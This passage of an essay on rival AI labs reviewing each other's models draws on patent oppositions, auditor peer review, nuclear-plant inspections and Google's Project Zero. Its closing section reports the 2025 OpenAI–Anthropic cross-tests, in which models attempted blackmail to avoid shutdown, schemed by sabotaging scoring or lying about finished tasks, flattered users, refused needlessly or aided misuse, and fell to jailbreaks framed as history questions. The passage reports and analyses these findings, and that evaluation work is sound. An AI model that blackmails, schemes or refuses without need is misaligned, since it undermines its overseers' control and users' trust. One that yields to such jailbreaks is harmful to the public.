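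The latest outcome figures, from USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026), cover October 2025 to March 2026. The board issued 244 final decisions in that period. It threw out all the claims at issue in 149 of them (61%), some in 46 (19%) and none in 49 (20%), so challengers won at least something in 80% of final decisions. But the office had refused to hear another 458 petitions, and others were settled or dismissed. Of all 875 petitions that ended in those six months, only 25% ended with the board rejecting claims or the owner conceding. Comparisons with other review systems therefore depend on which of the two rates is used.

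### Challengers with other motives

Because nearly anyone can file, some challengers don't compete with the patent owner. In 2015 the hedge fund manager Kyle Bass set up the Coalition for Affordable Drugs, which filed more than 30 petitions against drug patents. His fund could profit by betting that the owners' shares would fall. The coalition's first petition was against the maker of the multiple sclerosis drug Ampyra, whose shares dropped about 10% on the day it was filed. An investor who has made that bet profits when the shares fall, whether or not he later wins the challenge, much as a lab gains from a hold before anyone has ruled on its objection.

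Celgene, another target, asked the board to punish the coalition for abusing the process. The board refused, saying that "profit is at the heart of nearly every patent". In 2016 it ruled against two Celgene patents that the coalition had challenged, and an appeals court agreed in 2019. Even good evidence and expert judges don't always settle whether a challenger is right. The board upheld four of the Ampyra patents in March 2017, and later that month a federal judge in Delaware found the same four invalid.

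A worse case began in 2021, when a jury ordered Intel to pay $2.18 billion for infringing two patents owned by VLSI. A new company, OpenSky, copied Intel's earlier petition against one of the patents, then tried to get money from both Intel and VLSI. The USPTO's director found that OpenSky had abused the process and ordered it to pay some of VLSI's legal fees. But she let the review continue with Intel as the lead challenger, and in 2023 the board found every challenged claim unpatentable.

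Dismissing the petition would have punished OpenSky but left VLSI with a bad patent. An AI review could likewise fine a lab for withholding a real jailbreak until the day before launch, while still accepting its report.

Patent owners also complain about companies that challenge the same patent repeatedly. In 2016 the manufacturer General Plastic lost its first petitions against two Canon patents, then used the board's decision to improve its arguments and filed five more. The board refused them in 2017 and listed factors for judging later petitions, such as whether the challenger already knew of its new evidence when it first filed. Challengers reply that a petition has a strict word limit, that some patents have dozens of claims, and that owners often sue over several patents at once. Both sides' arguments seem fair. In AI reviews, it would also be useful to ask whether a rival raising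 a new objection already knew of the evidence when it raised its first.

### A gatekeeper changes its mind

In early 2025 the USPTO began refusing many more petitions without considering their merits. According to RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion*, the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, withdrew guidance in February that had limited such refusals. In March she took over the decisions herself and added new grounds for refusal, including the "settled expectations" of the parties when a patent has been in force for some years. John Squires, who became director in September, also took over decisions on whether to accept cases. Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report* adds that he tightened the rules on disclosing who is behind a petition and proposed a rule against reviewing many claims that had already been litigated.

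The USPTO accepted 68% of petitions in fiscal 2024, 50% in 2025 and 38% in the nine months to June 2026, according to its *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026). During those nine months, the director considered whether to use discretion to refuse 681 petitions and refused 407 of them (60%). Of the 416 petitions that reached a decision on the merits or other considerations, the office accepted 75%.

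If the refused petitions were about as strong as the others, the office turned away roughly 305 that would have passed (75% of 407). That may overstate the loss, because in some cases a court may have been about to decide the same question. Still, the petitions can hardly have become so much worse in two years, and results under the same statute changed greatly when different people applied it.

Companies responded by filing far fewer petitions. They filed 395 in those nine months, compared with the 1,433 that Rothwell Figg's *Trial Statistics Trends at the PTAB* counted in all of fiscal 2025, a drop of more than 60% on an annualized basis. Many turned to *ex parte reexamination*, in which the office looks at the patent again but the challenger takes little further part. According to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026), reexamination requests outnumbered new petitions for two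 quarters in a row. Unified Patents challenges patents itself and dislikes the new policy, but its count is easy to check.

Its report also says that an appeals court decision in November 2025, *In re Motorola Solutions*, suggests that courts may not be able to review these refusals, even if the challenger has promised not to reuse its arguments in court. An AI review body would probably want some power to refuse weak or repetitive objections without hearing them, because reading them takes time. The American experience is a reason to limit that power, especially if a politically appointed official holds it.

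### Before or after the grant

Some countries have let rivals object before a patent is granted, which can delay the grant. Comparing these countries with Europe and the US is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the effect of letting rivals delay a decision. The challengers and the evidence are broadly similar, but the laws and the patent offices' workloads also differ.

| | Europe | United States | India, before grant |
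|---|---|---|---|
| When | Up to nine months after grant | From nine months after grant | From publication until grant |
| Official fee | Under €1,000 | About $52,000 | None until 2024 |
| Patent in the meantime | In force | In force | Not yet granted |
| Time to decide | 19.1 months on average | About 18 months, normally | Often years |

Japan's patent office used to publish an application after an examiner had approved it, and rivals then had a few months to oppose it. The office had to deal with any oppositions before it could grant the patent. American companies complained that Japanese competitors delayed important patents for years by filing several oppositions against the same application. The usual example was the integrated circuit. Texas Instruments applied for a patent in Japan in 1960 and received a key one only in 1989, though the company added to the delay by splitting its application.

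In August 1994 Japan agreed with the US to end opposition before grant and to combine multiple oppositions into one proceeding, and the new system began in January 1996. The change thus came mainly from trade pressure over delay, which the US government applied on behalf of companies that stood to gain, so it doesn't prove that the Japanese opponents were insincere or usually wrong. Japan abolished opposition altogether at the end of 2003, leaving challengers with a more demanding invalidation trial, then brought it back in 2015 with a six-month window after grant. Japan apparently still wanted rivals to point out faults, but without letting them stop the grant.

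India still allows anyone to oppose a patent before it is granted, and some of these oppositions have succeeded. Novartis applied for a patent on a particular crystal form of the leukemia drug Gleevec. A cancer patients' group and several generic makers objected that it was a new form of a known substance, which Indian law doesn't allow companies to patent unless it works better. The patent office rejected the application in 2006, and India's Supreme Court upheld the rejection in 2013. In 2023 the office rejected Johnson & Johnson's attempt to extend its protection of the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline by four years. Two of the opponents had survived the disease.

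In both cases the opponents had found a problem that might have cost patients a lot of money. If Novartis had received its patent in 2006 and the dispute had taken the same seven years, cheap generic versions could have been off the market throughout. Hearing oppositions after a patent is granted avoids delaying good patents, but the public pays for bad ones while the case goes on.

Entresto shows the other side. Novartis applied for an Indian patent in 2007, and several opponents objected. The office granted the patent only in December 2022. It then revoked it in September 2025, after another opposition, little more than a year before it was due to expire. So the applicant waited 15 years for a patent that the office eventually decided it should not have granted. The opponents may well have been right from the start, but no one could have called this a quick way of finding out. (India's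 patent office had a large backlog, so the oppositions weren't the only cause.)

Indian law also let opponents file for free at any time until the patent was granted, so someone could file a new opposition as the office was finishing with the last one. The government changed the rules in March 2024. Opponents now pay a fee, 4,000 rupees for an individual and 20,000 (about $240) for a large company, and an official first decides whether they have a plausible case. The applicant has two months to reply instead of three. The fee is far too small to deter a drug company, so any effect on delay must come from the screening. Patients' groups worry that the screening could also block some sound oppositions.

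The European Patent Office lets anyone comment on a pending patent application, and it speeds up its examination if the commenter gives a name and reasons. A rival that only wanted to delay the grant would therefore do better not to comment. An AI review could copy this rule by moving a model to the front of the queue as soon as a lab objected to it.

### Would this work for AI models?

Challengers to patents succeed more often than drug petitioners partly because their evidence is easy to check. They can usually point to an older, dated patent or article that a panel can read. The US review board accepts only patents and printed publications as grounds for a challenge, so a challenger there cannot rely on a witness who says a similar machine was already on sale. The European Patent Office allows such arguments, but its appeal boards have traditionally wanted proof "up to the hilt" when the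 challenger holds all the evidence.

A jailbreak is fairly similar to a dated document, provided the developer keeps a copy of the version that the lab tested, since an update could otherwise make a true report look false. A claim about what a model could do with its safeguards off is more like the machine in 1998. The standard is also clearer for patents, because patent law defines "new" quite precisely, while developers don't agree on how dangerous a model has to be before they should hold it back.

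The people who decide patent challenges also do so professionally. The European Patent Office (EPO) finished about 2,900 oppositions in 2025, and its examiners already knew the technology. Nobody has comparable experience of judging claims about frontier models. The EPO's pace would be too slow for them, because a model could have several successors before a 19-month case ended.

It is less clear that cost keeps out weak challenges. Suppose a European opposition costs a total of €50,000. A challenger with a 27% chance of getting the patent revoked should file if that would be worth more than about €185,000 to it. With only a 2% chance, revocation would have to be worth more than €2.5 million, which is a lot for most inventions but very little for a blockbuster drug. A bill of $0.5 million wouldn't stop a large AI developer either, if the launch were important enough. The American bar on reusing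 arguments might do more, because the challenger loses the later use of arguments it wants to keep. Labs could adopt a version that requires an objecting lab to include everything it has found in its first objection. But the rule would be fair only if the developer left the model unchanged, since a new version can have new faults.

The most important difference from drug petitions is probably that a patent challenger has to win to benefit, and gains nothing from a slow decision. AI developers would be in the same position if they reviewed models already on sale, because a rival's model would keep earning money until someone upheld the objection. That would remove most of the incentive to file bad objections.

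It would also mean sometimes releasing a dangerous model. Patent offices can wait to correct their mistakes because European law treats a revoked patent as if it had never existed, and most of the harm in the meantime is financial. An AI developer may be able to withdraw a dangerous model, but it can't undo an attack that someone has already carried out with the model.

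## Rivals who go easy on each other

AI developers that reviewed each other would have to submit their own models to their rivals' judgment, whereas a brand-name drug maker can petition against a generic without submitting its own drugs to the generic maker's judgment. A lab that objects to a competitor's model in March may have to hand that competitor its own model in June, so it might leave a flaw out of the March report. *Mutual leniency* means rivals going easy on each other because each expects the other to review it in turn. It would leave real hazards unreported, and to an outsider the reports would look the same as reports on a run of safe models.

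### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs of equal size each launch a model every few months and review the other's. On the earlier assumptions, the reviewing lab gains $5.2 million from a one-week delay, and the developer, at the same profit margin, loses $15.6 million. For simplicity, suppose also that every objection, true or not, causes a one-week delay and costs nothing to write. The table shows each lab's profit from one round of reviews, in millions of dollars.

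| | B stays quiet | B objects |
|---|---|---|
| A stays quiet | A: 0, B: 0 | A: –15.6, B: +5.2 |
| A objects | A: +5.2, B: –15.6 | A: –10.4, B: –10.4 |

If the labs meet only once, each does better by objecting, whatever the other does. Both then end up $10.4 million worse off than if they had kept quiet. (Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.)

If they expect to meet again, each can stay quiet as long as the other does, and object to everything once the other has objected. A lab that breaks the peace then gains $5.2 million once and loses $10.4 million in every later round. If *r* is the chance, after each round, that there will be another, the average number of later rounds is *r* ÷ (1 – *r*). Staying quiet therefore pays when

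gain from objecting now < (*r* ÷ (1 – *r*)) × loss per round of the feud

With these figures, *r* only has to be above one third. Two labs that expect to compete for years would easily meet that threshold, and they wouldn't have to discuss going easy on each other.

The labs would also stay silent about serious hazards. If *r* is 90%, they can expect nine more rounds, and a feud would cost each of them about $94 million. Say a reviewing lab finds a flaw with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and the public backlash would cost that lab $2 billion. Reporting the flaw would save it $40 million on average and earn it $5.2 million from the delay, much less than the feud would cost. A lab that cared only about money would ignore harm to anyone else and report the flaw only if the chance of disaster were above about 4.4%.

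That threshold depends heavily on how long the developers keep retaliating. If they stopped after two rounds, it would drop to about 0.6%. It would also help if they retaliated only against false or trivial objections, but a developer that has just lost a week of sales to an objection is a poor judge of whether it was false or trivial.

### When leniency turns into attack

When few reviews are left, the threat of a feud is too weak to stop the labs from objecting. If *r* is 25%, a feud costs a lab only about $3.5 million on average, less than it gains by objecting now. A lab that is running out of money might expect few more reviews. If both labs know which review will be the last, both will object in that one, so neither has anything to lose by objecting in the one before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier review, so both labs object from the start.

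Labs of unequal size also have trouble sustaining mutual restraint. Suppose a small developer loses only $1.6 million from a week's delay but gains $5.2 million when its large competitor is delayed. Even if both labs always object to each other's models, the small one gains a net $3.6 million a round, so retaliation can't deter it. The large lab might raise no objections to the small lab's models and still face an objection to every one of its own.

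A single important launch can have the same effect. If *r* is 50%, a feud costs $10.4 million on average, so a lab will stop going easy on its rival when a delay is worth more than that to it, which is about twice the usual gain. Making all delays longer wouldn't change the lab's choice, because the feud would become more expensive too.

Frontier developers release models often and expect to keep doing so, which favors leniency. But they differ in size, and some of their leaders are openly hostile to each other, so some pairs of labs could stay quiet about each other's models while others object to everything. Leniency is harder to sustain when several labs review each model, because all of them have to stay quiet. The regular calls that Musk proposed would make leniency easier to sustain.

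### Auditors who reviewed auditors

American audit firms reviewed each other for 25 years. An audit firm checks whether a company's accounts are accurate, and investors rely on its opinion. In the 1970s, after frauds at companies including Equity Funding and Penn Central, a congressional subcommittee suggested that a government body inspect the auditors. Their professional association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), responded in 1977 with a voluntary peer review program. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) says that too few firms joined. AICPA members at first voted against making the program compulsory, but accepted this in January 1988, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had threatened to start its own inspections.

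Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, describe how the reviews worked for firms that audited public companies. Every three years, reviewers judged a firm's system of quality control by interviewing its staff and reading a sample of its working papers. They didn't redo any audits. They then published one of four opinions: clean, unmodified but with significant weaknesses listed, modified for serious weaknesses, or adverse for very serious ones.

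The firm under review could choose another firm as its reviewer, and did so in 914 of the 1,001 reviews that Hilary and Lennox studied. The AICPA feared collusion, so it barred any two firms from reviewing each other. Hilary and Lennox found no breaches of this rule, but it stops only direct exchanges of favors. The five largest firms could comply by forming a circle, each reviewing the next, and each would still know that writing a harsh report might make its own next review harsher.

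None of the largest accounting firms ever failed a peer review. In December 2001, the month Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte finished reviewing Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron's misleading accounts. Deloitte concluded that Andersen's quality control system gave reasonable assurance that the firm was following professional standards. Andersen announced the result on January 2, 2002. Eight days later, it admitted that its staff had destroyed many documents about Enron.

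Deloitte's report doesn't prove that Deloitte went easy on Andersen. Reviewers generally avoided audits in litigation, and a sample of other audits might have looked fine. A firm could also prepare for the interviews and tidy its paperwork, so even a hostile reviewer might have found little. But a system that could pass Andersen that month is not very reassuring, whether the reviewer was lenient or the tests were weak. The board that oversaw peer review conceded in 2002 that "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours" was the prevailing cynical view of it.

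The reviews of smaller firms seem to have been more useful. Hilary and Lennox counted how many public-company clients each firm gained and lost in the year after its review. Firms with clean opinions gained 3.5% on balance, those with significant weaknesses lost 0.3%, and those with modified or adverse opinions lost 6.8%. Clients hadn't moved this way in the year before the opinions came out, and they reacted only to weaknesses they couldn't have seen for themselves. This is good evidence that clients learned something from the opinions, though clients can also act on a wrong opinion.

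It is less clear that this carries over to AI. The median firm in the study had 25 staff and one public-company client, so it could often pick a reviewer that it hardly competed with and would never meet again. The frontier developers are much more like the five big firms, which met everywhere. (Hilary and Lennox left Andersen out, because its review finished as the scandal was breaking.)

Audit firms were more likely to give an unfavorable opinion when they reviewed a direct competitor, perhaps because they understood its work better or wanted its clients. Firms that got a bad opinion also tended to change their reviewer for strategic reasons. If AI developers picked their own reviewers, they would probably drift toward lenient ones, even if no two labs ever reviewed each other.

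The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 ended peer review for the auditors of public companies and handed the job to inspectors at a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Löhlein notes that many researchers see this as trading expertise for independence. In the studies he surveyed, both systems were linked to better audits, but investors and other outsiders didn't seem to find either kind of report very useful. The new inspectors used the old peer reviews to pick out weaker firms for their first round, so they evidently thought the reviews had some value. The firms with the worst peer reviews were also the most likely to leave the AICPA's program once public inspections began.

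### Nuclear plants with a shared fate

American nuclear utilities set up a peer review system that has a much better reputation. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that another accident anywhere would ruin all of them.

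About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching people work and comparing what they do with best practice elsewhere. INPO staff lead the team, which includes engineers and operators on loan from other utilities. The plant gets a rating from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's head showed them to all the chief executives, company by company. The utilities' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

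INPO is backed by a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down. That power mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO's peer reviewers had recognized early that management was to blame, but had criticized it privately for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

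Safety improved a great deal in INPO's first decade. Automatic emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a plant, fell by roughly three quarters. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so not all of the improvement was due to INPO.

In the two-lab game, a reviewer gains $5.2 million when its competitor is delayed. Most utilities gained about nothing when another utility's plant closed, because in INPO's early years nearly all of them had a monopoly in their own territory. A utility in Georgia won no customers when a plant in Pennsylvania closed, but it stood to lose a lot from an accident there. Its engineers therefore had a strong reason to report real faults and little reason to invent them.

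AI developers would share that fate only in a disaster. They sell to the same customers, so a modest accident at one lab might help the others. INPO is a good model for hazards bad enough to threaten the whole industry, but the audit firms are a better guide for an ordinary jailbreak.

Critics of INPO object mainly to its secrecy, since people who live near a plant can't find out its rating. A group founded by Ralph Nader's organization Public Citizen asked the NRC for its copies of INPO reports and sued when it refused. In 1992 a federal appeals court sided with the NRC, reasoning that companies would voluntarily share less with the government if it published what they gave it. The court was probably right about that, and operators may well speak more frankly to visitors who won't quote them in public. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from detecting leniency. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse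 plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO's teams or the government's inspectors catching it.

### An experiment on competing reviewers

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) tested directly whether competition makes reviewers less fair. Participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted them to one of three exhibitions. There were 144 participants, according to Balietti's own account in The Conversation, *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*. In each of 30 rounds, three other participants scored every picture from 0 to 10, and pictures that averaged more than 5 were exhibited.

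In some sessions, an artist earned a fixed amount for each picture on show. In others, all the artists in an exhibition shared one prize, so each received half if two pictures got in and a third if three did. A reviewer who had entered the same exhibition could therefore earn more by giving a good picture a low score.

Times Higher Education reported that participants marked down their rivals when they were competing. Reviewers also agreed with each other less and rejected more pictures. To find out whether they were just being more selective, the experimenters collected 23,627 ratings from people online who had nothing at stake. By those ratings, the pictures exhibited under competition were no better on average, because reviewers had rejected good ones as well as bad ones. Competition did lead the artists to produce more varied and innovative work.

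These reviewers attacked each other even though they had 30 rounds in which to become lenient. But they were strangers who couldn't make a deal, and the result depended on the average of three scores, so a generous reviewer couldn't count on a favor in return. Two AI developers that review each other by name would find it much easier to trade lenient reviews.

Scoring a drawing is also a matter of taste, so nobody can prove that a 3 should have been a 7. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about vague objections than about jailbreaks that a developer can rerun.

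### The fear of collusion among AI labs

Some people already suspect the AI companies of being too friendly. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this made subscriptions less valuable, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

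The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They give up little by conceding this, because the right to petition would usually protect such requests anyway. They will have difficulty proving that the companies made an agreement, since four executives who endorse an idea on the same day may have made a deal or may just think the same thing. No news of a ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

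The companies disagree about how much the law allows. Amodei's essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for one. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, repeated this three days after the essay. He said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and compared this to the way airlines cooperate, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

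Both positions could be correct, since they may be about different things. Telling a rival about a jailbreak does little to reduce competition, but agreeing with a rival on when to release new models clearly reduces it. Cross-lab review would involve some of both, and most of the legal risk would come from joint decisions to hold back a model.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage labs from joint safety testing even when it would clearly do good. The International Center for Law & Economics makes a similar point and mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests of each other covered only models already on sale. Antitrust worries might be one reason for that limit, but the companies also had an obvious commercial reason to keep unreleased models from each other, so an antitrust waiver alone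 might not change much.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption. Claims Journal reports that it would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill of this kind. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The version Claims Journal describes would help a lab that wanted to warn competitors about a hazard, but it wouldn't obviously protect an agreement to delay a launch, because it covers sharing information.

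Many officials and critics doubt the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration used that term for the companies' request for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They may be right, but a sincere company would make the same request.

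In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals that coordinate the rollout of new AI capabilities for safety reasons. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge their plan. One noted the "long history" of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The steel makers who packed a meeting to keep out plastic tubing are an example. Another worried that officials would start weighing safety against competition, which the Supreme Court may have ruled out in 1978, when it rejected engineers' argument that they should be allowed to ban competitive bidding because low bids would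 lead to dangerous buildings. Only one expert the Chamber quoted was open to an exemption.

The Justice Department and the FTC have a chance to give that guidance. The Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that they are updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they last issued in 2000. For cross-lab review, the most useful guidance would be on whether rivals can test each other's unreleased models if a neutral party makes any decision about delay.

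Antitrust guidance or an exemption would do little to prevent mutual leniency. The main worry in this dispute is that rivals will agree to slow down, but labs that go easy on each other don't slow anything down, and they may never have agreed to be lenient. A tester who remembers how the last review went can move a finding from the summary to an appendix, and the competitor's tester can do the same a few months later. The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade requires an agreement, so prosecutors couldn't use it against labs that did this without one.

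## Rivals testing products already on sale

A lab that tests a competitor's model after launch can't delay the launch. It can publish its findings, and the competitor may lose some customers, but the competitor keeps earning money from the model while the two sides argue. Google has reviewed competitors' software this way since 2014, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

### Google's 90-day deadline

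Project Zero is a team of Google employees who look for security flaws in widely used software, including software from Apple, Microsoft and Google itself. The team sends the maker a technical description of each flaw and gives it 90 days to release a fix. If the maker does so in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, to give users time to install it. Otherwise, the team normally publishes the details at the deadline. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days.

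Google Project Zero (2019) says its researchers used to let the maker choose the disclosure date. Many fixes then took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Under Project Zero's deadline, one maker responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled how often it issued security updates. Google names neither company and may have picked its best examples.

Since February 13, 2015, a maker can get an extension if it commits to releasing a fix within 14 days after the deadline. The table uses the team's totals up to July 2025, and the figures for the earlier period were calculated by subtraction.

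| | Before the extension | Since the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a 90-day deadline | 204 | 1,927 |
| Fixed within 90 days | 169 (83%) | 1,629 (85%) |
| Fixed in the extra 14 days | – | 238 (12%) |
| Published without a fix | 35 (17%) | 60 (3%) |

The share of flaws fixed within 90 days barely changed, so software makers don't seem to have slowed down because a two-week extension was available. The extension accounted for nearly all of the drop in flaws published without a fix.

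These figures measure speed, not accuracy. They cover only flaws that the team lists as new or fixed, and leave out reports that the maker declined to act on, which the team publishes immediately with its own assessment of the maker's answer. Still, makers wrote about 2,000 patches, which they wouldn't have done if the flaws didn't exist. By comparison, the FDA granted 8% of the drug petitions filed between 2011 and 2015. The difference is probably mainly because a software maker can reproduce the flaw on its own computers, so nobody has to rule on who is right.

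A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) pointed out that Google benefits when published flaws reduce confidence in competitors' products. The reader also noted that half the flaws then listed under Project Zero's newest rule were in Google's own products. Google's product teams get the same deadline as everyone else. When Project Zero finds a flaw in another company's software that Google uses, it doesn't give Google a head start on protecting itself, which it admits "can make things a little awkward at the office sometimes".

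The team had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, once to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers. Four of the ten involved Samsung modem chips that Google also used in its Pixel phones. Those flaws were serious enough to justify a delay regardless of who made the phone, but a company that reviews its rivals will have trouble proving that its exceptions are fair.

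### Two days before a patch

A dispute with Microsoft, a competitor, led Google to add the 14-day extension. In January 2015, Google's deadline for a Windows flaw expired two days before Microsoft's monthly security update, which included the fix. Microsoft had asked Google to wait, but Google published the flaw on schedule. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response center, complained publicly that this looked more like an attempt to catch Microsoft out than like principle, and that customers might suffer.

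Google introduced the extension a month later. Google Project Zero describes a case with the same two-day gap, without naming Microsoft, and calls the extension "a reasonable compromise".

The timing alone is weak evidence that Google meant to embarrass Microsoft. With monthly updates, about one deadline in 15 will expire in the two days before an update by chance, and Project Zero handled about 200 flaws (not all of them Microsoft's) before it changed the rule. Google had also committed to the date three months earlier. A fixed deadline makes it much harder for a rival to choose a damaging moment, though it can also force the rival to publish when waiting would be more sensible.

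The 90-day period, however, starts when the team reports a flaw, not when it finds one. A company that wanted to hurt a competitor could hold back a flaw and report it 90 days before a big product launch. The competitor could prevent the harm by fixing the flaw early, which would also benefit users.

Since July 29, 2025, Google has also announced each report within about a week of sending it, as a trial. Each notice includes the recipient, the product, the date of the report, and the date the 90 days run out (Willis, 2025). For example, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that the team sent Apple at least three reports on October 30, 2026, with deadlines on January 28, 2027. The trial also covers Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind that uses AI to find flaws. Google hopes the notices will help companies that build on other companies' software prepare for a fix.

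Google argues that such a notice is of little use to attackers, because all complex software has flaws. It should be of little use to customers for the same reason, but some might still take a long list of Apple flaws as a reason to buy a Google phone. For AI models, a lab would find it harder to deny that it had waited if the filing date were public and anyone could compare it with the developer's logs.

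Publishing an unfixed flaw is riskier with AI models than with ordinary software. Google Project Zero says that publishing software flaws hardly helps attackers, because most flaws are only one part of an attack and the rest takes skill and money. But a jailbreak may be a paragraph of text that anyone can paste into a chat window, so a lab that published an unfixed one when a deadline passed could do real harm. However, an AI developer can often add a filter on its own servers within days, without waiting for millions of people to install an update. A much shorter deadline than Project Zero's 90 days would therefore be reasonable for most jailbreaks.

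Google's interests also align more closely with its competitors' than an AI developer's would with its rivals'. People use Google's search engine and browser on Windows computers and iPhones, so Google benefits if those are secure. OpenAI gets no similar benefit from a safer Claude, except a lower risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on August 27. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies also tested their own models for comparison. All six models were already on sale, so this was not a pre-release review. Newer models have since replaced them.

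OpenAI (2025) reached the Claude models through a public API. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, so the results show how the models behaved with less protection than in ordinary use. The tests examined how the models tended to behave. Neither company tried to establish the full extent of the models' abilities, such as whether they could break into a company's network.

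The table gives the main results. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering users even when they are wrong. *Scheming* here means acting against instructions or lying about it, such as claiming to have finished an impossible task.

| Test | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of the Claude models; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly weaker |
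| Answering factual questions without looking anything up | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; almost no difference between the companies |
| Helping with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini much more willing than o3 or the Claude models |
| Sycophancy | Anthropic | Some in all models; Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 most often went along with users' delusions |
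| Blackmail to avoid a shutdown | Anthropic | All models would attempt it in some invented scenarios |
| Refusing when there was no need | Anthropic | o3 did so in about 4% of extreme cases, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |

OpenAI's jailbreak test took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. Its scheming test used 13 scenarios, developed with the evaluation group Apollo Research, and ran each 100 times. In one scenario, the model learned that its research funding depended on a test score staying low, and the testers checked whether it would sabotage the scoring.

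Anthropic relied more on AI testers. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another agent investigated each model 50 times, in sessions of about 100 turns. Anthropic's researchers also built some scenarios by hand, including the ones about blackmail.

Anthropic's most serious finding was that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help to simulated users who asked about making drugs, developing biological weapons or planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. OpenAI's jailbreak test had put o4-mini among the more robust models. The results are compatible because OpenAI mostly tested disguised requests, while Anthropic sometimes gave the model permissive instructions and then asked directly. But someone who read only OpenAI's results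 would have thought o4-mini safer than it was, which supports Musk's argument that developers shouldn't grade their own work.

OpenAI's most useful finding about Claude was that it was vulnerable to harmful requests phrased as questions about the past. Both Claude models explained "the most effective tactics for promoting racism" when asked what had worked historically. They listed tactics such as segregation laws, propaganda and discriminatory lending, all of which are in history textbooks. OpenAI also reported that the same approach got its own model, o4-mini, to describe how restaurants fake temperature logs and tamper with meters before a health inspection. Both count as successful jailbreaks, but o4-mini's answer would be more useful to someone with bad intentions.

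### How honest were they?

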